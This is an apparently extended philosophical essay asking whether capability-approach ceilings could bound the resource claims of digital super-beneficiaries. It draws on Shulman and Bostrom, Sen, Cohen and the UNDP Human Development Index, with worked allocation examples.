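# Capability ceilings and the claims of digital super-beneficiaries

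## Super-beneficiaries, capabilities and three kinds of ceiling

A super-beneficiary is a being that gets far more well-being from a given amount of resources than any human can. The idea goes back to an objection that the philosopher Robert Nozick raised in 1974 against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Each transfer to a monster raises the total, so a utilitarian seems bound to approve every transfer until nobody else has anything left.

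In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom argue that computers could one day run such beings. A digital mind here means a mind that runs on computer hardware and has interests that matter morally. The median participant in the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) put the chance that one will ever exist at 73%, using a definition that requires roughly a human's capacity for welfare. Shulman and Bostrom consider the word "monster" pejorative and replace it with "super-beneficiary". They write that on a simple utilitarian view, once super-beneficiaries exist, humanity ought to give them all its resources, and perish if it is no longer useful. They do not think giving up utilitarianism settles the matter, because most people accept that a being with more to gain has a stronger claim to state aid or scarce natural resources. If so, super-beneficiaries could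 crowd humans out without anyone violating a right.

The capability approach, introduced by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen in 1979 and later developed in a different direction by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, offers another way to compare claims. Its adherents judge how people are faring by what they are able to do and be, and many set a level of each ability that everyone should reach. If that level were also the most a digital mind could claim, a super-beneficiary's claims would end long before it had absorbed the world's resources. No published work appears to apply capability ceilings to digital minds; *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) treats AI as a kind of technology. The arguments for ceilings come from debates about human beings, and extending them to digital minds is new and may not work.

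### Nine paths to superhuman welfare

Shulman and Bostrom list nine paths by which digital minds could outdo humans in welfare per unit of resource. Such minds could be quick to copy, cheap to keep alive and fast in their thinking. They could feel pleasure more often or more intensely, and their wants could be easier to satisfy, or stronger. They could attain more knowledge, friendship and other such goods, and a designer could build them at whatever size yields the most welfare for the cost. Several of these paths matter only on a particular theory of well-being, but cost of living matters on almost any theory. A digital mind needs no housing or transport, does not age or fall ill, and runs on hardware whose price has been falling for decades. In their hypothetical example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, and so would sustain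 120 months of life instead of one. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper contains little evidence that digital minds would be cheap to sustain, beyond the expected fall in hardware costs.

Subjective speed works differently, because one individual can keep using more resources to get more experience for itself. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire. A mind with enough hardware might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year, and Shulman and Bostrom take experienced time to be the right measure of what it gains. They expect that at low speeds, doubling the hardware would roughly double the experience, with costs rising near the limits of the technology. Some participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* raised the possibility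 that welfare depends on objective duration instead, in which case running a mind faster would not increase its welfare.

Two of the paths concern pleasure. Hunger, boredom and tolerance limit human pleasures, and a designer could relax these limits in a digital mind so that it spends more of its time in good states (hedonic skew). More speculatively, a designer could make the states themselves better than any a human brain can have (hedonic range). The argument for this second possibility is evolutionary. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having any more offspring, while no single meal or mating matters as much per second, so natural selection favoured extreme pain more strongly than extreme pleasure. An engineered mind need not share this imbalance. The forum reply questions both possibilities, because a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it,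 and because it is hard to say what would make one mind's pleasure more intense than another's. Its author leans towards the view that the greatest possible pleasure is equally intense in every mind capable of pleasure.

If well-being consists in getting what one wants, an easy way to create a super-beneficiary is to give a mind wants that are easily satisfied. Shulman and Bostrom's example is a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. A mind with superhumanly strong wants is harder to make sense of. In the standard theory, if a utility function *u* represents an agent's choices, then so does *au + b* for any positive *a*. Multiplying the utilities by a thousand changes none of the agent's choices, so we cannot use these numbers alone to tell whether one agent wants something more than another does. That comparison requires a further principle to put the two agents on a common scale,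 and the choice of principle is contested.

The remaining factors are objective goods and the size of the mind. Objective goods, such as knowledge and friendship, are those that some philosophers count as good for a person whatever her attitude to them, and many have no obvious upper limit. As minds get bigger, their welfare may grow more slowly than the resources they need, in which case vast numbers of tiny minds produce the greatest total welfare, or it may grow faster, in which case a few giant minds do.

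Reproductive capacity fits the list badly. Software is easy to copy, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans, but according to the forum reply, a large number of minds is not evidence that any of them turns resources into well-being efficiently. The objection is right about the definition, but it weakens the paper's main argument less, since Shulman and Bostrom distinguish at the outset between the collective benefit to many mass-produced minds and the benefit to one exceptional mind. This distinction matters for ceilings because a ceiling on what each individual can claim does not limit the number of individuals.

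Efficiency alone does not make a mind a utility monster either. The mind that wants there to be fourteen stars is as efficient as a mind could be, but it gains nothing from more resources because its only desire is already satisfied. Nozick's monster has to keep gaining from each further unit of resources, however many it already has. Perhaps this is why participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* used "super-beneficiaries" for individual minds with a superhuman capacity for welfare, which concerns how much welfare a mind can have rather than how efficiently it produces it. The hard case for any theory of distribution is a mind with both features, which gains a lot from the first unit of resources and still gains a lot from the millionth.

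A super-patient, in Shulman and Bostrom's vocabulary, is a being with superhuman moral status. The philosopher Shelly Kagan holds that the weight of an interest depends on the status of the being who has it, and that status varies in degree with psychological capacities. On the simplest version of this idea, the strength of a claim is the size of the benefit multiplied by the status of the beneficiary. A super-patient has unusually high status, whereas a super-beneficiary gets unusually large benefits. Other philosophers deny that anything could rank above the full moral status of a human being. Shulman and Bostrom rest most of their case on super-beneficiaries and assume only that digital minds could have a status equal to ours. A capability ceiling mainly affects the size of the benefit. If it reduces the benefit that counts to zero, the claim is zero however high the status, but a super-patient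 below the ceiling would keep its advantage. If high status brings special duties instead of acting as a multiplier, a ceiling on benefits may not affect those duties.

### Functionings, capabilities and conversion factors

A functioning is something a being does or is, such as being well nourished, moving about or taking part in public life. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not one takes it up. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be equally undernourished, but only the one fasting could eat. Legal permission alone is not enough for a capability. A citizen who has the right to vote but no way to reach a polling station lacks the capability to vote.

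How much functioning a resource yields depends on who has it and where. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates this with a bicycle, which provides a good deal of mobility to an able-bodied adult who learned to ride as a child, but very little to someone who never learned or whose legs cannot turn the pedals. Capability theorists call the factors that make this difference conversion factors, and group them as personal (strength, health, skill), social (whether custom lets women cycle) or environmental (whether there are decent roads).

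The same vocabulary applies fairly easily to a digital mind. Imagine one that runs on rented servers and wants to keep up a conversation with the people around it. Computing power is the resource, and following the conversation is the functioning. The efficiency of the mind's program is a personal conversion factor. A law that allows or forbids it to pay for its own server time is a social factor, and the speed of the chips and the local price of electricity are environmental factors. The difference between functioning and capability also carries over. Suppose the owner of the servers can stop the program at any time. The mind is running now, but it is doubtful that it has a real opportunity to keep running.

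Moving from welfare to capabilities changes who counts as an efficient converter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* describes a person without legs who finds her bicycle delightful. She gets plenty of utility from it but still has no transport. Similarly, a digital mind with boundless capacity for bliss but no ability to do anything would be a super-beneficiary in welfare with very few capabilities. Several of the nine paths therefore matter much less under the new measure. Intense pleasures and easily satisfied preferences count for little, although capability theorists do treat feeling happy as one functioning among others. Low subsistence needs and fast thinking still matter, since a mind that needs little energy to stay alive, or can learn a language in an afternoon, also converts resources into capabilities efficiently.

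### Metric and rule

A theory of distribution needs at least a metric and a rule. The metric is what the theory measures, such as resources, welfare or capabilities. The rule is how that thing should be distributed, whether to maximize the total, to give everyone equal amounts, to prioritize the worst off, or to ensure that everyone has enough. Utilitarianism combines a welfare metric with a maximizing rule, and Nozick's utility monster depends on both. This combination moves resources away from sick and disabled people and towards whoever converts resources into utility more efficiently, which was one of Sen's reasons in 1979 for seeking another metric.

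His replacement changes only the metric, so it does not dispose of the monster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the capability approach leaves the distributive rule open. Nussbaum and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defend accounts on which everyone should have enough, while Sen never committed himself to a single rule. If a capability metric is combined with a maximizing rule, the monster returns as whichever being turns electricity into real opportunities most efficiently. A rule of priority for the worst off gives less weight to gains at higher levels, but a large enough gain can make up for the lower weight. An equal division treats the efficient converter as needing less than others to reach the common level, which helps humans, but that level is not fixed and rises with the supply.

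An upper bound therefore has to come from something other than the metric, possibly from the list of capabilities that count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that flying like a bird and living to 200 like an oak are not *human* functionings, so they are excluded from an evaluation of human lives however much someone might enjoy them. Nobody knows whether an equivalent list for digital minds would exclude a thousand years of experience in one calendar year. Some philosophers hold that every capability counts, in which case the list excludes nothing.

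Another possible source of a ceiling is a threshold, the level of a capability that each individual is owed. A threshold alone sets only a minimum. Nussbaum lists ten capabilities and wants governments to guarantee a minimum of each, but she calls her theory partial and leaves open what justice requires once everyone has reached the minimum. To get an upper bound from her thresholds, one has to add a rule that claims of justice stop there. Strict sufficientarianism is such a rule, since it holds that justice requires only that everyone have enough. The case for guaranteeing a minimum does not justify this rule, so it needs its own defence.

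### Counting, claiming and holding

"Ceiling" can mean three things, each with different consequences for a digital mind. A counting ceiling is a level above which the measure does not record gains. A claim ceiling is a level above which further gains are real, but an individual has no claim of justice to them. A holding ceiling is a level above which others may deny an individual more because someone else lacks enough.

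The purpose of the measurement could justify a counting ceiling. Researchers who want to know who is deprived need not distinguish between a comfortable life and a splendid one, though according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an assessment limited to basic capabilities leaves out how well people above the minimum are doing. A claim ceiling requires a moral reason why others owe people nothing more once they have enough. A holding ceiling requires scarcity and a surplus that could make up the shortfall. The philosopher Ben Davies describes an approach to sufficiency, found in debates about both justice and the environment, on which people may have to give up goods they are not entitled to so that everyone can have enough. Breena Holland has made a related argument in environmental ethics for limits on the capabilities that people may choose to realize.

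The simplest ceiling to write down is the counting ceiling:

measured capability = min(achieved level, ceiling)

The function "min" picks the smaller of the two values, so measured capability rises with what the individual achieves until it reaches the ceiling, then stays flat. An individual at the ceiling is saturated, meaning that further resources add nothing to the measured result. Saturation differs from diminishing returns. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that in a very rich future humans might do 90% as well with 0.01% of all resources as with all of them, presumably because human beings can only make so much use of wealth. Those diminishing returns would come from human limits, whereas the flat part of the formula comes from the measure and would be there even if the individual went on gaining as steeply as before.

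In an example based on Shulman and Bostrom's energy figures, one unit is the energy that keeps a human alive for a month. A human then needs 12 units for a year, and a digital mind, at ten mind-years per unit, needs 0.1. Suppose there are 12.1 units for one human and one digital mind, and the digital mind can use extra energy to run faster with no loss of efficiency. The greatest total of experienced life comes from giving everything to the digital mind, which lives through 121 years while the human dies. Dividing the energy by need would yield only two years in all. The result changes if we measure the capability to stay alive through the calendar year, with the full year as the ceiling. The digital mind reaches the ceiling with 0.1 units, and the remaining 12 would add nothing to its score but are enough to keep the human alive for the year. Under the ceiling, the efficiency that made the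 digital mind look so dangerous helps the human, because it leaves more energy to share.

The ceiling has no such effect below its level. With only 6 units to share, a planner who adds up the capped scores still serves the digital mind first, because it needs so little to reach a full score. The human gets the remaining 5.9 units, or just under half a year. One such mind takes almost nothing from the human, but digital minds are easy to copy, and a great many of them would use up all 6 units.

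A claim ceiling can lead to much the same payments as a counting ceiling at the same height. If an individual's claim is the distance to the ceiling, anyone at or above it has no claim, whether or not the surplus is recorded. The two ceilings differ when resources are left over. Suppose everyone has reached the ceiling and some processor time stands idle. Under a counting ceiling, giving the time to a digital mind is no better than wasting it. Under a claim ceiling, the gift does real good, though the mind could not complain of injustice if nobody made it. A holding ceiling does not apply here, since everyone has enough. It applies when a digital mind already has the processor time and a human has too little. The other two ceilings leave open whether anyone may take the time away in that case.

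Whether a particular ceiling answers the super-beneficiary problem depends on two questions. The first is whether it limits the claim itself or only what gets measured. A counting ceiling may limit only the measurement, just as bathroom scales that stop at 150 kilograms do not limit how much a person can weigh. If the gains above the ceiling are real, and nobody has given a reason why they should ground no claim, then a digital mind can fairly object that its interests have gone unmeasured.

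The second question is whether the level of the ceiling has any basis other than measurements of human beings. The illustration with the energy units worked because the ceiling was one calendar year of staying alive, a sensible unit for creatures who all live at about the same speed. A digital mind that thinks a thousand times faster might reasonably ask why its year should be the human one. Davies examines an assumption he finds in both of the debates he draws on, that the goods to which people are entitled must be universally valuable *to humans*. This assumption would settle in advance much of what a digital mind could claim, though it may look harmless when only humans are considered. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be an odd coincidence if the human size of mind turned out to be the most efficient for producing welfare, although that result might be less surprising to someone who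 defines well-being by human nature. A ceiling set at the top of the human range raises a similar suspicion, and its defenders would need a reason for that level that a digital mind could also accept.

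## Sen's pleasure-wizard and the division of a fixed supply

Sen first proposed measuring capabilities in a lecture at Stanford, *Equality of What?* (Sen 1979), which asks what people should have equal amounts of. He tests each answer on a disabled man who competes for income with a "pleasure-wizard", a being much like a super-beneficiary. The wizard gets twice as much utility as the disabled man from any level of income. Sen sets no ceiling on anybody's claims, so we can use the lecture to examine how far a new metric and an egalitarian rule can restrain an efficient being without a ceiling.

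### Equal marginal utility

The simplest problem in the lecture is how to divide a cake of fixed size. Each person gets utility only from her own slice, and each extra crumb adds less than the one before. A utilitarian who wants the greatest total should divide the cake so that everyone has the same marginal utility, meaning that one more crumb would be worth the same to everybody. The philosopher Richard Hare argued that giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests leads to utilitarianism, so its defenders can call equal marginal utility a kind of equality. If everybody had the same utility function, they would all get equal slices and be equally well off. Sen regards that result as an accident, since people's utility functions in fact differ.

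Suppose a human, A, and a digital mind, B, have 100 units of a resource to share. A gets a utility of √*x* from *x* units, and B, a pleasure-wizard, gets 2√*x*. If A has *a* units and B has *b*, their marginal utilities are 1/(2√*a*) and 1/√*b*. Total utility is highest when these are equal, which happens when √*b* = 2√*a*, so *b* = 4*a*. A utilitarian therefore gives 20 units to A and 80 to B, leaving A with a utility of about 4.5 and B with 17.9. With 50 units each, they would have had 7.1 and 14.1. The utilitarian gives the smaller share to A, who would be worse off than B even with an equal share.

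The gap widens quickly as B becomes more efficient. If B gets *k* times as much utility as A from any amount, its share is *k*² times A's. If B is ten times as efficient as A, it gets 99 of the 100 units. If B is a thousand times as efficient, A gets a ten-thousandth of one unit.

Sen qualifies the example in two ways that matter for digital minds. First, someone who has less utility at every income may still gain more from the next unit, and a utilitarian would then favour him. So if one unit made a digital mind permanently blissful, a utilitarian would give the other 99 to A. Second, utility must be a fact about the individual, such as how much pleasure it feels. If everyone's utility were instead scaled so that morally important gains always counted as large, maximizing the total could never favour the wrong person, but only because the scale would already include moral judgments. The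 2 in B's utility function must therefore represent something in B's mind, not someone's opinion of how much B matters.

### Equal utility and equal goods

An obvious remedy is to equalize total utility instead of marginal utility. Sen examines leximin for this purpose, a rule that compares outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is, and settles ties by looking at the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. In the example, a planner who follows leximin reverses the utilitarian division, giving 80 units to A and 20 to B, so that both have a utility of about 8.9. The more efficient B is, the less it gets, and a mind ten times as efficient as A gets one unit instead of the 99 it would get under the utilitarian division.

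Leximin has the opposite fault to utilitarianism, because it ignores how much people stand to gain or lose, and how many of them there are. A planner who follows it prefers utilities of 3 and 2 to utilities of 4 and 1, and would still prefer them to 10 and 1. Sen considers a milder rule, which applies leximin only when exactly two people's interests are at stake and allows numbers to count in other cases. But this rule entails full leximin under two standard conditions, which are that it must rank every possible distribution of utilities and must compare two outcomes using only the utilities in them.

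This matters more in a world where minds are easy to copy. Under leximin, a small gain for one wretched human outweighs large losses to a billion contented digital minds, as long as they all remain better off than the human. A single wretched digital mind would have the same priority over all of humanity.

A rule that combined the two to avoid both faults would still use only information about utility. Sen calls the view that only utility matters in judging outcomes welfarism, and borrows an objection to it from the political philosopher John Rawls. Some people enjoy seeing others with less liberty than themselves, and a welfarist has to weigh this pleasure by its intensity, like any other. If B took intense pleasure in the subjection of human beings, that pleasure would count in favour of subjecting them. Sen points out that to reject welfarism, one need only think that such pleasures count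 for less than equally intense pleasures from food or work, not that they are wrong.

Rawls's own metric is an index of primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, which any rational person is presumed to want. If A and B have the same rights and opportunities, each gets 50 of the 100 units under this metric. B gets nothing extra for its talent for pleasure, and nobody gets more for having expensive tastes, whereas under leximin a person who needs champagne and caviar to reach a normal level of utility would get the money for them. But the disabled man gets nothing extra either. Sen thinks this is hard on him, and that such cases are not rare, because people's needs vary with their health, climate and even body size. He accuses Rawls of a kind of fetishism, of treating goods as the advantage itself instead of looking at what they do for people.

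### The cheerful disabled man

Sen changes the example to show that no mixture of utility and primary goods is adequate. The disabled man still gets less utility than others from an extra unit of income, but he is now as happy as everyone else because he has a jolly disposition, or low aspirations, or a heart that leaps up at every rainbow. A utilitarian has no reason to pay for his treatment, because the money would produce more utility elsewhere. A planner who equalizes utility has no reason to pay either, because he is not short of utility. He also has the same primary goods as others. If we still think that he has needs that others should meet, something other than utility or primary goods must explain why.

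Sen explains this by saying that the man lacks a basic capability, the ability to move about. Other basic capabilities are being able to meet one's nutritional needs, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. He calls equality in these "basic capability equality". He admits that it raises a problem, since someone has to combine the different capabilities into one index, and he expects the weights to vary between cultures. The problem would presumably be greater between humans and digital minds than between human societies.

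### One hundred units of functioning

Suppose next that the planner measures what A and B can do with the resource instead of how much utility they get from it. A needs 2 units of the resource for each unit of functioning and B needs 1, so B is again the more efficient converter. The divisions are as follows.

| What the planner aims at | Units to A | Units to B | Units left over |
|---|---|---|---|
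| Greatest total utility | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Equal utility | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Equal goods | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Greatest total functioning | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Equal functioning | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Functioning of 20 for each, and no more | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Greatest total functioning, counted up to 60 each | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Equal functioning, up to 60 each | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 |

Changing the metric does not help A if the planner still maximizes. Sen notes in his closing remarks that one could use an index of capabilities as utilitarians use utility, and judge each claim by how much it would add to the index. A would then get nothing, compared with 20 units under the utilitarian division, though this is because of the shape of the curves. Utility in the example has diminishing returns, so A's first few units add more than B's last few, but functioning does not, so B's hundredth unit adds twice as much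 as A's first.

Without any ceiling, an egalitarian planner gives A twice as many units as B, and each achieves a functioning of 33.3. B's efficiency lowers its share because B needs less than A to reach the same level. If B needed only a hundredth of a unit for each unit of functioning, it would get half a unit and A would get the other 99.5. Someone who accepts equality of capabilities therefore does not need a ceiling to protect humans from one extremely efficient digital mind.

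B might object to how much it gives up for equality. In Shulman and Bostrom's energy example, a human costs 120 times as much to keep alive as a digital mind. If A needed 120 units for each unit of functioning and B still needed 1, equalizing their functioning would leave both at about 0.8, though B could have reached 100 with the whole supply. This is the same complaint as the one against leximin, applied to capabilities instead of utility. Sen offers equality of basic capabilities only as a partial guide to what is morally good. His emphasis on *basic* capabilities also weakens the objection, since equality in being able to move about or eat need not mean equality in everything a mind can do.

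Under maximization, only a ceiling limits B's share in this example. If the ceiling is 20, B gains nothing that counts beyond 20 units, and A can have the 40 it needs. Both then reach the ceiling, and neither has a claim based on functioning to the remaining 40 units. An egalitarian planner using the same ceiling would divide the supply the same way, because the two rules give the same result whenever there is enough to bring everyone to the ceiling.

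Raising the ceiling to 60 brings the disagreement back. A would need 120 units and B 60, but only 100 are available. A planner who maximizes functioning up to the ceiling serves B first and leaves A with 40 units, which gives A a functioning of 20. The egalitarian planner divides the units as before, because equalizing functioning brings A and B only to 33.3 each, below the ceiling.

At one ceiling, the maximizing planner treats A as well as the egalitarian does. If the ceiling is *c*, A gets 2*c* units as long as both can reach it, and 100 − *c* units once they cannot. A's share is therefore greatest when *c* is 33.3, which gives A 66.7 units, the same as under equality. But that value of *c* depends on the size of the supply and how much each of them needs. A ceiling based on what a decent life requires would fall there only by chance, and a planner who deliberately put it there would be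 using equality to set the ceiling.

### Whether a talent for happiness creates a claim

The cheerful man's happiness does not cancel his claim to help. The example is meant to show that a person can have a claim without being short of utility and without gaining much utility from the help. It leaves open whether a large gain in utility can also ground a claim, so it does not show that happiness is irrelevant to claims or that B's talent for turning resources into utility gives B no claim to them. Similarly, the fact that someone can be owed a debt without being poor does not show that poverty never gives anyone a claim to help.

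Sen does not draw the inference himself. One of his complaints against Rawls is that the index of primary goods makes happiness irrelevant to how urgent a claim is, which is a much stronger position than calling happiness an inadequate guide. He writes that completely separating a person's interests from her happiness or the fulfilment of her desires "seems difficult to justify". He also insists that his case against utilitarianism does not depend on disadvantage always outweighing efficiency. A theory that gave some weight to both would conflict with utilitarianism, which counts only the gain. If we extend this to digital minds, B has some claim because it would gain so much.

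Sen doesn't specify how much weight "some" means, and for a super-beneficiary the weight matters a great deal. Suppose B is twice as efficient as A, and a planner maximizes total utility but multiplies A's utility by 1.5 because A is worse off. A then gets 36 units and B gets 64. A multiplier of 2 would give them 50 each. Both divisions look like reasonable compromises in this case. If B is a thousand times as efficient as A, however, a multiplier of 1.5 leaves A with about 0.0002 units. A fixed weight that protects the disabled man from Sen's wizard therefore gives a human almost no protection from an extreme super-beneficiary.

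The planner could also give weight to both kinds of claim by putting them in order. It could first bring both individuals to a functioning of 20, which takes 40 units for A and 20 for B, and then use the remaining 40 to produce as much utility as possible. With the original utility functions, all 40 go to B, so the final division is 40 and 60. B benefits from its talent, and A keeps 40 units however efficient B becomes. The priority given to A's functioning protects A. The ceiling on B's functioning lets the planner honour this priority without neglecting B, because B's needs take up only 20 units. If the required level were 60, the needs would exceed the supply, so nothing would remain to distribute by utility and the planner would have to decide whose needs come first.

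### Cheap preferences

The cheerful man is content partly because he expects little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among Sen's main concerns about using utility to judge how people are doing. People can get so used to harsh circumstances that they stop wanting what they cannot hope to have. A designer could give a digital mind the same contentment from the start. One example from Shulman and Bostrom is a mind that wants somebody to press a particular red button at least once.

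Like the mind that wants there to be fourteen stars, this one gains nothing from further resources once its preference is satisfied. If well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, it is also no worse off than anyone else, so it has no further claim under either welfare rule. A company that wanted obedient, inexpensive labour would then have a reason to build minds that want very little. A capability metric gives the opposite result, because it considers whether the mind can refuse work or keep itself running, and a satisfied mind might be able to do neither. For the same reason that a happy disabled man still has a claim, a digital mind keeps its claim even if it is designed to be easily satisfied.

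However, a digital mind that is easily satisfied need not have strange or stunted wants. Some theories of well-being exclude unreasonable preferences, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass, or require that a person endorse her preferences. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could meet such conditions. A digital mind might want love, knowledge and achievement, as we do, but need few resources to get close analogues of them in virtual reality.

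The political philosopher G. A. Cohen discusses a human being with this kind of luck in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), using an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Jude starts out with very modest desires, then reads Hemingway and acquires a taste for watching bullfights. He now needs more money than before to be as happy as other people, but still less than they need. If everyone should have equal opportunity for welfare, Jude must stay poor, because he could have been happy on his original small income. If everyone should have equal resources, as Dworkin holds, Jude gets the same income as anybody else. Cohen rejects both answers. He would let Jude have the money to go to Spain, but thinks it reasonable to give him somewhat less than the normal income because he is so good at getting welfare from resources.

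Treating B in the same way would give it fewer than the 50 units of an equal division, but more than the 20 that would make its utility equal to A's. Cohen has no formula for the deduction. He thinks people should have equal access to advantage, which includes both resources and welfare, but he admits that he cannot say exactly what belongs under "advantage". Still, on his view, having preferences that are easy to satisfy counts against a claim. This is the reverse of the super-beneficiary argument, and it does not rely on a ceiling.

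Cohen judges a disadvantage mainly by whether the person could have avoided it or could now overcome it. People who need a lot of money for kidney dialysis have a claim of justice to extra resources, but people who need it because they buy their groceries at Fortnum's, an expensive London shop, do not, since they could walk to a street market. The human need for food and warmth is like the need for dialysis, because nobody chooses to have a body that requires them. A digital mind that ran on wasteful code it could easily rewrite would be more like the shopper at Fortnum's.

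The test is harder to apply to a digital mind's wants. No mind chooses the preferences it starts with, so an expensive one would be bad luck, but a mind that could delete the preference in a second could also easily overcome the disadvantage. Cohen considers a similar case, in which people love a kind of music that is expensive to perform and turn down free training that would rid them of the taste. He thinks we might still be right to subsidize a concert hall for them, because they regret what the music costs but not their love of it. By the same reasoning, a digital mind that values having an expensive preference might still have a claim, even if it could edit the preference away.

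### Benefits the metric leaves out

Welfarists object that a capability metric ignores real benefits. In *Primary Goods, Capabilities, or ... Well-Being?*, Kaplow (2007) directs this objection at theories that assess people by several different means to fulfilment, among which he includes capabilities. He argues that departing from what such a theory requires can generally make every individual better off.

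Suppose a planner guarantees A and B the same levels of mobility and conversation, and spends 10 units on a robot body for B. B hardly cares about moving around. It would much prefer to spend 5 units on faster conversation and give A the other 5, and A would happily agree. If the planner insists on the robot body, both are worse off than they need to be.

The objection is also strong against a planner who leaves resources idle because everyone has reached a ceiling. In the earlier example, 40 units remained after A and B had each reached a functioning of 20. Dividing them equally would raise A's utility from 6.3 to 7.7 and B's from 8.9 to 12.6, yet the capped measure would show no improvement. This is a problem for a counting ceiling but not for a claim ceiling, because defenders of a claim ceiling accept that gains above it are real.

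But Kaplow's argument concerns changes that benefit everyone. It supports letting B use the surplus, but not letting B also take the 40 units that A needs, because that would make A worse off. This second transfer is what makes super-beneficiaries alarming. To justify it, a welfarist has to add a rule for trading one individual's losses against another's gains, and Sen disputed this step with his pleasure-wizard example.

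Capability theorists might reply that they care about freedom rather than welfare. Kaplow anticipates this and argues that his result is also a problem for anyone who values freedom, autonomy or consent. If A and B would both choose to give up the robot body, respect for their choices is an awkward reason to insist on it. A capability theorist can loosen the guarantee and let them make the exchange, but would then no longer be requiring the same set of capabilities for everybody.

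A different reply is that the conflict is mostly an illusion. According to *Capabilities vs. Opportunities for Well-being*, the most plausible version of the capability view is identical to a slightly generalized version of the view that justice concerns opportunities for well-being. On that account, the metric need not leave out any real benefit. But this reply makes it harder to limit B's claims. If an opportunity for well-being is a capability, so is B's capacity for extraordinary happiness, and anyone who wants a ceiling has to explain why it should exclude gains that the metric recognizes.

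Kaplow accepts that theories based on means have some appeal, but he thinks the appeal is instrumental. This seems plausible for digital minds. It is easier to find out whether B can hold a conversation than whether it enjoys the conversation twice as much as A does, and if resources depended on enjoyment, B and its owner would both have a reason to exaggerate it. A government might sensibly use a capability measure for these reasons, but the justification would lapse if someone discovered a reliable way to compare B's happiness with A's.

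Cohen gives a related example of a man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterward, which an expensive medicine would prevent. Cohen believes that egalitarians would want him to have the medicine because of his welfare, not because of any inability to move. He uses the example against Dworkin's equality of resources, but a measure of functionings that left out pain would have the same gap. A digital mind could be at the ceiling for thinking, communicating and acting while suffering terribly.

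The natural fix is to add freedom from pain to the list of capabilities. This concedes to Cohen that welfare matters in itself, but it does not support B's claim to unlimited bliss. Freedom from pain has an upper limit, which is feeling none, and unlike a limit set in calendar years of life, it does not depend on measurements of human beings. It would not limit the resources needed to relieve pain, which might be very large for some minds.

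Cohen's best-known criticism of Sen is that "capability" is the wrong name for what Sen had found. Cohen agrees that something important lies between having goods and getting utility from them, such as how well nourished a person is, but he distinguishes what goods do for people from what people can do with them. *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* (Begon 2015) explains how Cohen developed the criticism in later work, where he called the intermediate category "midfare". Food nourishes a baby although the baby exercises no capability in getting it, and an adult benefits from living in a place without malaria even if they did nothing to get rid of it. Cohen concluded that Sen's account of well-being was too "athletic", because it ignored benefits that people receive passively. Sen answered that he had never intended any athleticism, and that active choice is only one part of living freely.

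Begon finds this answer unconvincing, since it stretches the word "freedom" to cover good things that merely happen to someone. She replies that capabilities are a goal for public policy, not a complete account of well-being. She can then accept that passive benefits improve people's lives and still hold that a government should aim to give people control over their lives. She compares two disabled women. One can go out because volunteers are kind enough to help her, and the other has helpers who must do as she asks. Sen treats both women as having the capability to go out, but Begon thinks only the second has the kind of freedom that policy should secure, because the volunteers' goodwill might run out.

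The choice between these accounts affects how much a digital mind needs to reach a ceiling. A mind whose owner is kind enough to keep it running gets the benefit Cohen wanted to count, and might need only electricity to reach the ceiling. On Begon's account, it would still be below the ceiling until it had secure control over whether it keeps running.

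## The Human Development Index and poverty counts: ceilings in working measures

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes two statistics that grew out of the capability approach and already contain counting ceilings. The Human Development Index (HDI) ranks countries by health, education and income, and the Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) counts people who lack several basic things at once. Their designers had only humans in mind, so the examples with digital minds below use invented numbers.

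### The index and its bounds

UNDP introduced the HDI in 1990 as an alternative to judging a country's development by its income per person. Kula et al. (2025) trace the index to the work of Sen and the economist Mahbub ul Haq. Its three dimensions are a long and healthy life, knowledge, and a decent standard of living. UNDP scales each indicator from 0 to 1 between a minimum, which it calls a "natural zero", and a maximum, which it calls an "aspirational target". UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) lists the following bounds.

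| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum | UNDP's reason for the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years | A realistic target for many countries over the last 30 years |
| Expected schooling of children | 0 years | 18 years | Equivalent to a master's degree in most countries |
| Average schooling of adults | 0 years | 15 years | The highest average projected for 2025 |
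| National income per person | $100 | $75,000 | Income above this should not directly raise a country's score or rank |

The dollars are adjusted for differences in prices between countries. For health and schooling, the formula is

index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

and the education index is the average of the two schooling indices. For income, UNDP applies the same formula to natural logarithms:

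income index = [ln(income) − ln(100)] / [ln(75,000) − ln(100)]

The HDI is the geometric mean of the three results, which is the cube root of their product. Benin, for instance, had a life expectancy of 60.8 years in 2023, which gives a health index of (60.8 − 20)/65, or 0.628. Its education index was 0.396 and its income index 0.550, so its HDI was 0.515.

UNDP's *Human Development Report 1994* fixed maximum and minimum values for the index's indicators. The maximum for life expectancy was 85 years, as it is now, and the maximum for adult literacy, then one of the indicators, was 100%. A literacy rate cannot exceed 100%, but people can live past 85 and earn more than $75,000, so those two maxima are choices.

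### Incomes above the maximum

Without the cap, a country with an income of $150,000 per person would have an income index of 7.313/6.620, or about 1.10. At $300,000 per person, the index would be about 1.21. The cap gives both countries an index of 1.

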